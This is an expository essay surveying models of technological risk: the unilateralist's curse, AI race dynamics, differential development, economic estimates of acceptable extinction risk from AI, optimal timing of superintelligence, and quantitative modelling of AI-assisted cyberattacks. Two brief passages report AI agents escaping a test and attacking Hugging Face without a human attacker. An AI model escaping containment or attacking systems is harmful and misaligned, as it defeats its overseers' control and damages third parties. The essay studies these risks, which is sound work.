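Bombs that are easy to make are dangerous because some people are malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group of well-meaning people can also do harm if any one of them can act alone. In 1859, for example, many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, who thought that a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

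Suppose ten research groups could each publish a dangerous result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 50 groups, it is about 92%. Even when most groups judge correctly, the most optimistic one determines whether the result is published. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

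In the full model, each group's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each group has a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile, and with four groups there is an even chance that at least one acts. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of ten groups acts is only about 1%. The curse is therefore worst when a step is only slightly harmful, or when its effects are so uncertain that the errors are large.

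Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. Groups can share what they know, though this may be unwise if the information is dangerous. They can also set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, four groups get the best results if each acts only when its estimate exceeds 1, rather than 0. A third option is to defer to a law, a vote or an agreed decision-maker, as biologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research in 1974. Even a rule as weak as requiring each of the ten groups to get one other group's agreement before publishing would cut the chance of a mistake from 40% to about 9%.

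Vetoes create the opposite problem. If ten governments must all approve a beneficial treaty and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 40% chance of failing.

These figures change if the groups' errors share a cause, as the failures of backup pumps in a reactor can. If all ten groups rely on the same flawed paper, the chance that someone publishes is 5%, not 40%. A vote would not help in that case, because the groups would all vote the same way.

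*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied those around them have done a great deal of good, and that society already discourages them enough. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to persuade doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues accept that following their principle throughout history might have done more harm than good. They suggest that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that scientists once deferred too much but may now defer too little.

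The model assumes that everyone wants the same outcome, so some of the counterexamples don't fit it. Tubman and the slaveholders she defied, for example, wanted different things. Semmelweis is a better counterexample, but other doctors could test handwashing and stop if it failed, whereas nobody could recall Austin's rabbits. One commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would have let Semmelweis argue for his theory while still restraining Austin. The principle is most useful for irreversible steps that many people could take.

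### Racing to the precipice

Competition can lead people to take risks even when they judge those risks correctly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI with these rules:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
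4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle on safety levels that none of them would gain by changing alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Suppose there are five teams, μ is 2, enmity is 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each team has a one-in-five chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2 = 0.005, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005 × s. But a disaster is also 0.01 more likely if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002. A team gains by cutting safety whenever 0.005 × s is more than 0.002, so every team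 keeps cutting until s reaches 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 60%. In general, when nobody knows any capabilities, the teams settle on s = μ/(e × n), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or on full safety if this is 1 or more.

The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
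|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and in this model a larger number of teams does too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities also raises it. A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety, and two leading teams that know they are close will both neglect precautions.

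These patterns have exceptions. If capability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 10), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 0.75% to 0.04%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity still at 0.5, letting each team see its rival's capability as well as its own lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

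The team with the highest score always wins in this model, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the leader of two rivals a 1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)) chance of winning, where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own. Rivals who discover a wide gap compete less, and this usually outweighs the corner-cutting by those who discover they are level. Public information is more dangerous only when small leads are highly decisive, so the warning against sharing information is not a general rule.

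*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the model. Two states gain knowledge as they race, and each can wait to use the technology until it knows how to do so safely. The effect of a close race depends on the state that is behind. If that state is only moderately hostile or is far behind, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up makes disaster more likely. If it is very hostile and only a little behind, cutting corners on safety is its best chance of winning, so catching up makes disaster less likely.

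A government deciding whether to slow a rival down would therefore need to know how hostile and how capable the rival is. Neither model includes a way to measure hostility, and a government that guesses wrong could choose the policy that increases the danger.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose a state can deploy a fast version of a technology with a 50% risk of disaster or a slower version with a 5% risk, and it chooses the slower one. Researchers then reduce the fast version's risk to 20%, and the state switches to it because it decides that the advantage is now worth the danger. The risk the state takes has risen from 5% to 20% because the fast version became safer. If researchers had reduced the fast version's risk below 5%, switching would not have raised the risk.

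Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model one way out of a race, in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the "Atoms for Peace" bargain, but in the model both sides comply out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer.

All these models assume that the competitors know they are taking a risk. A team that believes its system is safe will not slow down just because its rivals have become friendlier. A second opinion, the remedy for the unilateralist's curse, would help it more.

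### Differential technological development

Even if a dangerous technology is likely to arrive eventually, it may still be possible to have protection ready when it does. In 2002, Bostrom proposed doing this through "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* credits the idea to a 2014 book by Bostrom, but also describes a much older precedent. The Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China, tried to make wars of aggression impractical by teaching cities to withstand sieges.

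Delaying a dangerous technology or speeding up the defence against it reduces risk by shortening the time between the two. Suppose a technology creates a 2% yearly risk of disaster until someone invents a defence ten years later. The total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Delaying the technology by three years and inventing the defence two years earlier would cut the gap to five years and the risk to about 10%. This would be worthwhile even if nobody could prevent the technology for good.

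Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Some, such as the electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code, make a dangerous technology safer. Others, such as seat belts, protect people from it. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less risk. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number sold, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Solar power is Sandberg's main evidence that deliberate, long-term support can speed up a technology, although the early support came partly from people worried about running out of fossil fuels.

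He puts more weight on speeding up protective technologies than on slowing down dangerous ones, partly because a single funder can do it alone. The arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse then helps society. If ten funders each have an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful vaccine project, there is still an 89% chance that at least one will pay for it.

But people often cannot tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. Hiram Maxim thought his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from what defines a technology, as with making a virus more transmissible, or when the technology improves gradually. General-purpose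 technologies are much harder to judge because they have many different effects.

Laser enrichment of uranium could make nuclear power cheaper. Tabarrok argues that companies in law-abiding countries would obey a ban on it, while a government that wanted bombs would ignore the ban, so it might mainly stop peaceful work. Bostrom acknowledges that good timing doesn't solve the problem if defending against a technology always remains much harder than attacking with it. The results of Stafford and colleagues suggest that a protective technology could also lead someone to deploy a risky one too early.

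### Cremer and Kemp's objections

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticize a tradition of research on human extinction that Bostrom helped found. They argue that researchers in this tradition treat dangerous technologies as if they arrived by themselves, and then study only how to survive them. They trace this approach partly to Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", according to which people will eventually obtain every important capability unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

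The urn fits this description fairly well, since the balls are already inside and nobody chooses what goes in. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the political and economic forces that produce dangerous technologies. They also doubt that competition always selects the most powerful technology. They note that water mills were more efficient and reliable than steam engines early in the industrial revolution, but factory owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in cities with plenty of poor workers.

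They ask why fine-tuning the order of inventions worldwide would be easier than banning the dangerous ones. Sandberg answers that bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in strong demand. They work better when it requires large, visible facilities, when few people want it or when one authority can decide. This is a good reason to fund protective technologies as well, but a much weaker argument against banning technologies that need large facilities. Slowing a dangerous technology also often requires the same enforcement as banning it.

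Cremer and Kemp say the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon seems to have curtailed research. Sandberg also counts it among the more successful bans, but points out that American attempts to modify the weather during the Vietnam War were limited and unreliable, and that nobody has developed militarily useful weather control since. Governments may have given up something they did not expect to work, so the treaty is weak evidence that they would give up a powerful weapon.

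Bostrom is less of a determinist than the urn suggests. He recommends staying out of some lines of research, and he argues that timing matters even if every technology is bound to arrive. But Cremer and Kemp are right that the tradition has tended to neglect moratoria. They complain that Ord's book *The Precipice* treats AI as the greatest risk of the next hundred years and then recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying it. Since then, the heads of several AI companies have called for slower development.

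Their other main criticism is that these models reduce risk to a list of hazards. Researchers who study natural disasters also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable those people are and whether the response could make things worse. A moderate volcanic eruption can cause a catastrophe if it disrupts infrastructure that much of the world depends on. The easy bomb in Bostrom's example would kill far fewer people if most of the population lived outside large cities. Whether a ball is black therefore depends partly on the society that draws it. Bostrom's hypothesis allows for this to some extent, since it depends on how well states can police and cooperate, but it leaves out many other factors that affect how many people a disaster kills.

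Cremer and Kemp also worry about how governments respond to fear. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where leaders had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. Bostrom's case for policing depends on the assumption that more control means more safety. The correlation casts doubt on that assumption, but it does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, since countries with such laws may differ in other ways.

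They want citizens, not just a small group of specialists, to decide which risks are worth taking. This is feasible for AI, whose dangers people already discuss in public. It would have been much harder for the easy bomb, because asking a citizens' assembly to ban glass and batteries would have meant explaining that people could use them to build a bomb.

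## Economic models of how much extinction risk to accept for growth

Deciding which risks are worth taking also requires knowing what people would gain. The consultants who assessed virus research found no common unit for its benefits and dangers. Economists use utility, a measure of how good a life is for the person living it, and several have used it to ask how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth and longer lives that advanced AI might bring.

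### The acceptance rule

Suppose a technology will either kill everyone at once, with probability d, or make everyone permanently richer. If death counts as zero utility, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − d) × u(richer future) ≥ u(present),

where u is the utility of a year of life. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − u(present)/u(richer future).

The rule requires a dollar value for being alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the roughly $10 million value that American economists put on the life of a typical 40-year-old. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes annually.

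If today's consumption is 1 and the utility of living at that level is 6, the utility of other levels depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a curvature parameter. At curvature 1, utility is logarithmic, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69. At curvature 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. The first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so utility never reaches 7.

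If consumption rises fiftyfold, logarithmic utility rises from 6 to 9.91, so the largest acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 6/9.91, or about 39%. With a curvature of 2, utility rises only to 6.98, and the largest acceptable risk is about 14%.

| Consumption rises | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 50-fold | 39% | 14% | 8% |
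| Without limit | Anything below 100% | 14% | 8% |

If the curvature of utility is 2, people risk the 6 units of utility they already have to gain at most one more, however rich they might become. Utility has no upper limit at a curvature of 1, so a large enough increase in wealth justifies almost any risk of extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses curvature values above 1.

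### Jones's figures

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six times a person's annual consumption, so the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and they should stop running the AI once it is worth ten times their annual consumption.

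With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about 33%. With a curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not run the AI at all, because the first year's loss of 12% exceeds the gain of 10%. Jones calls both yearly risk figures "completely made up".

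His second model has a single decision and a more realistic alternative to AI, in which the economy still grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The gamble is less attractive here because people who refuse it will get richer anyway. At curvature 2, the largest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 14% to 7%.

| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
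|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and 1% of people die each year. Together these rates make the future worth about 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of life at a constant standard of living. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Even if nobody got richer, that gain would justify an extinction risk of 1 − 50/67, or about 25%.

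### How much to spend on safety

People can also pay to reduce a risk instead of accepting it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI will be at least that dangerous over the next decade.

At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, the maximum would fall to about 1%. His fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he tried, even when it gives no weight to future generations. The Stanford Graduate School of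 Business (2026) quotes him as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

This result is more useful than the risk cut-offs because a government can act on it without deciding whether to stop AI. But nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy, and 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, which is more than a field as small as AI safety could spend well at first.

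### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Jones's models treat a world without the new technology as safe from extinction. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggested instead that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for safety. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) separated state risk, which comes from having dangerous technologies, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones.

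State risk accumulates for as long as people stay at a dangerous stage. Suppose the present stage carries a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction and will last 100 years, after which the world is safe. The total risk is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to about 10%. If progress stops, the stage never ends, and the total risk passes 86% within 1,000 years.

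The example assumes that a safe stage exists. If the danger never falls far enough, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see reason for hope because, as people get richer, giving up some consumption hurts less and staying alive is worth more. A sensible government therefore accepts rising danger at first and later spends more to reduce it. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

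In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if curvature is above 1, the same assumption that makes Jones's society cautious. At or below 1, people value extra consumption too much to ever give up enough of it for safety. Safety measures must also be able to reduce the danger from new technology without making people poorer.

In a simulation with curvature 1.5 and a present risk of about 0.1% a year, the risk peaks in about 25 years, and civilization has a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If a technology produced the same jump, a one-time extinction risk of 1.1% would cancel the gain. The argument for general economic growth is therefore much weaker when applied to speeding up a technology that might itself be dangerous.

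Faster growth can also fail to reduce the risk, or can raise it:

- **Safety does not keep up.** In one of the paper's examples, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule that divides the yearly risk by four each time the elapsed time doubles. If technology multiplies the risk by less than two over the same period, civilization can survive. If technology speeds up and multiplies it by more than two, catastrophe becomes certain.
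- **The risk comes from each invention.** If every new technology carries a fixed risk, as in Bostrom's urn, drawing the balls faster changes only the date of the disaster. If developing several at once makes each more dangerous, speed makes things worse. Safety spending can offset this when one measure covers many experiments, as testing wastewater for new diseases does, but every laboratory still needs its own protective equipment.
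- **Governments do not buy enough safety.** Rich countries may keep taking risks because they fear their rivals, as a commenter objected in a discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge these limits and do not oppose regulation. In their main model, growth reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. In a newer version (2025), they conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may well be high. This is a good argument against halting all technological progress indefinitely, but it is much less relevant to pausing one dangerous technology while the rest of the economy grows.

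### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Jones notes that delaying AI until it is safer may be best, but he leaves this option out of his model. Bostrom, who proposed the urn analogy, addresses delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He considers only people alive now and assumes that successful superintelligence would cure ageing.

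People today can expect to live about 40 more years. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more. If launching superintelligence would either kill everyone, with probability x, or lower death rates to that level, it would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

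These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Waiting is often better than either. Suppose the launch carries a 20% risk and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. At first, waiting lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year. About 2.5% of people die each year, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the net loss from waiting is slightly under 2% a year. The two rates become equal after eight months, which is the best time to launch.

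The table gives more of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The middle column discounts future years by 3% a year, and the last column adds the assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

| Launch risk today, and how fast it falls | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now |
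| 50%, falling 1% a year | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50%, falling 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |

The best time to launch hardly depends on the other assumptions when safety work progresses quickly, but if progress is slow, changing the discount rate can shift the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting decades.

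Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The policy depends on safety work speeding up as he expects and on developers being able to contain the system while they study it. If a system could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, part of the danger would come before the pause began.

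He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might push development into secret military programmes, or let chips and algorithms improve so much that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Objections to the models

Bostrom's result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Eight billion people each gaining 1,360 years would gain about 11 trillion years of life in total. If humanity could otherwise last another million years at its present size, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 trillion. A long delay for a small improvement in safety could then be worthwhile, even though everyone alive today might die waiting. One commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that earlier generations following its reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality.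 Replying to a different critic, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately.

Jones counts future people, but discounts them. At a curvature of 2 or 3, lowering the discount rate pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that a very low discount rate instead makes risks above 90% acceptable, because longer lives permanently speed up population growth. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy justifies at most a 50% risk. Jones presents this version to show that his point doesn't depend on population growth. He is right, but population growth accounts for much of the acceptable risk in the first version.

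Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object to relying on future generations for a different reason. Giving them full weight would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments cannot demand. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

Consent is a harder problem, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission but an AI company could risk the lives of billions of people who never agreed. Bostrom rightly answers that analysing a choice does not settle who should make it, but people would choose differently depending on their age, health and income. Old or ill people gain more from an early launch than young, healthy people. In the curvature-2 example, someone consuming $20,000 a year should accept up to a 29% risk for unlimited wealth, someone consuming $40,000 up to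 14%, and someone consuming $80,000 only 7%, so no single limit suits all three. Some people who might gain also object. *full speed ahead*, whose author is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Jones and Bostrom also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. By Bostrom's arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Most people would not accept that, which suggests they care about something that average life expectancy leaves out. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

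The models' inputs are also uncertain. Economists estimate the value of life from small risks and curvature from ordinary differences in wealth, so applying either to extinction and a fiftyfold rise in consumption is a large extrapolation. There is no historical record from which to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction. Calculation errors can also change the results. A follow-up to Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added the option of pausing, but in August 2025 its author reported a coding error. With the corrected code, pauses were worthwhile in some cases where the original results had shown they were not.

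### Lessons that survive different inputs

If a year of life is worth three times annual consumption instead of six, the acceptable extinction risk for a fiftyfold rise in consumption goes from 39% to 57% with logarithmic utility and from 14% to 25% at curvature 2. If it is worth twelve times, the figures fall to 25% and 8%. The percentages are poor guides to policy because they depend so much on this assumption. But at curvature 2 or more, wealth beyond the first few doublings adds very little utility at any of these values, so even a vast increase in wealth cannot justify a very large risk.

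Longer lives also matter at all three curvatures. In Jones's model with 10% growth, halving the death rate adds more than 20 percentage points to the acceptable risk in each case. The economic case for launching a dangerous AI therefore depends heavily on the medical advances it would bring, and on whether people could get them more safely another way. Bostrom agrees that if treatments for ageing were likely to arrive without superintelligence, waiting as long as 50 years might make sense.

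Waiting is worthwhile only while the added safety outweighs what people lose by the delay, so a decision-maker needs to know how quickly safety is improving as well as how large the risk is. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows the initial risk, and developers run tests as they make the system safer. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes four tests out of five, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a launch date in advance. American officials in 1976 could similarly have made vaccination conditional on a second outbreak. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

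## Risk models of AI-assisted attacks and their place in AI law

Bostrom's testing model assumes a known link between test results and catastrophe, but nobody knows that link for real AI systems. Developers can measure how many hacking problems a model solves, but the harm that follows also depends on who wants to attack, whom they target and how well the victims defend themselves. Since 2025 a few research groups have tried to estimate the link, mostly for cyberattacks, while lawmakers have begun to require AI companies to assess catastrophic risks.

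### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

The same rise in a model's score on a hacking test can lead to very different amounts of damage. Suppose a new model solves 80% of the problems, up from 40% for the previous model. Damage may hardly change if most potential victims have already fixed the flaws the model can find, but it could rise tenfold if the new ability removes the one obstacle that was stopping thousands of unskilled criminals.

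Most AI companies' safety rules rely on capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds for cyberattacks that leading developers had published by 2025. Many used words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. Most compared a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with what attackers could do without AI, so each in a long series of small increases could look acceptable. The thresholds also generally gave no probabilities.

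A few companies included numbers in their risk thresholds. The start-up Magic set one threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain serious attacks. OpenAI's 2023 framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but a later version dropped this figure. Such numbers are easier to check than terms like "significant", but they don't measure how many people would use the cheaper methods or how much damage would result.

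### Six steps from a test score to expected damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to fill this gap. Their method, developed at the research organization SaferAI, has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities for cyberattacks. Modellers use past incidents and plausibility to pick a small, representative set.
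2. **Split each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Modellers break the chance of success down further, into stages that the attacker must complete.
3. **Set a baseline.** Incident records and case studies supply a value for each factor in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI.
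4. **Choose indicators.** These are usually benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers give to many AI systems.
5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts judge how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total.

For the third step, the team tested whether its reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, was paying attention. It secretly falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent the expert, who objected to all three.

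The fifth step is a form of expert elicitation. For each factor, experts answer a question like "If this is the hardest problem an AI can reliably solve, how likely is an attacker with that AI to complete this stage?" Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then compare their reasons and estimate again, which the CDC's advisers did not do in 1976.

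A hypothetical example shows how the factors combine. Attackers attempt a four-stage attack 100 times a year, and each stage succeeds half the time. The chance of completing all four stages is 0.5^4, or 6.25%, so about six attempts succeed each year. With AI, attackers make 150 attempts a year, and each stage succeeds 60% of the time. The chance of completing all four stages rises to 0.6^4, or about 13%, so about 19 attempts succeed each year. These two modest changes triple the number of successful attacks, and if each one costs its victim $1 million, expected damage rises from about $6 million a year to $19 million.

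Most of the increase comes from higher success rates at each stage. The extra attempts multiply the number of successes by 1.5, while raising the success rate of each of the four stages by a fifth multiplies it by 1.2^4, or about 2.1. AI can help more at stages that were harder to begin with. It can improve a stage that already succeeds 85% of the time by a factor of at most 1.18, so SaferAI's researchers don't ask experts about stages above that level. A stage that succeeds 5% of the time could improve twentyfold. Defenders therefore have most to fear from an AI that makes the hardest stages much easier.

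Nobody would know that the new success rate was exactly 60%, so an expert gives a range for each factor. In the last step, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of results lets a modeller say, for example, that expected damage has a 90% chance of exceeding a certain sum.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to espionage by the most capable states. They used two benchmarks of 40 problems each, Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws). Their estimates for "current" AI refer to October 2025, when they assumed the best systems could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

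Experts who knew both AI and cybersecurity were hard to find, and only nine of the 43 people the team approached agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, and the team says such a study takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

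The models estimated higher expected damage with current AI than in the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose further for an AI that could solve every problem in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI raised the risk mainly by attracting more attackers, and in others by making attacks more successful or more damaging. The models did not show AI consistently helping beginners more than skilled attackers, although amateur email fraud had the largest increase.

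Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought current AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall probably comes from how they expressed uncertainty. Some baseline ranges had a long tail of very high values, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more even ones. Suppose a baseline puts the damage from an attack at $1 million, with a one in 20 chance of $100 million. The average is about $6 million. Someone who believes AI makes attacks worse might raise the usual figure to $2 million but forget the rare case, which would cut the average by two-thirds. The lower estimates in these two scenarios are therefore weak evidence that AI was reducing any danger.

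The scenario that both groups assessed gives another reason for caution. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was sometimes more than ten times as large. If human experts would also have given higher estimates for the other eight models, those models understate the effect of AI. But the human estimates had flaws too. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

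Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. AI systems have also improved greatly since October 2025, so even a perfect estimate from then would be out of date.

The choice of scenarios has dated too. SaferAI's researchers favoured familiar kinds of attack because they expected new kinds to be a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face with no human attacker behind them. Such attacks would be hard to assess with the researchers' method because there is no past rate to use as a baseline, though the incident does not prove their estimate of the share wrong.

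### Asking whether a threshold has been crossed

A company deciding whether to release a model may care less about the risk in dollars per year than about whether that risk has become intolerable. Jackson and colleagues propose answering that question with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the ones it influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its possible states, given the states of the variables that point to it. When new evidence arrives about one variable, a program updates the probabilities of the others.

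Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model can run convincing fraud on a large scale. A model with this ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 90 would have the ability and pass, while 180 would pass without it. If the new model passes, the probability that it has the ability rises from 10% to 90/270, or 33%. The network then uses the 33% to update its estimates of whatever depends on the ability, such as the share of frauds that succeed.

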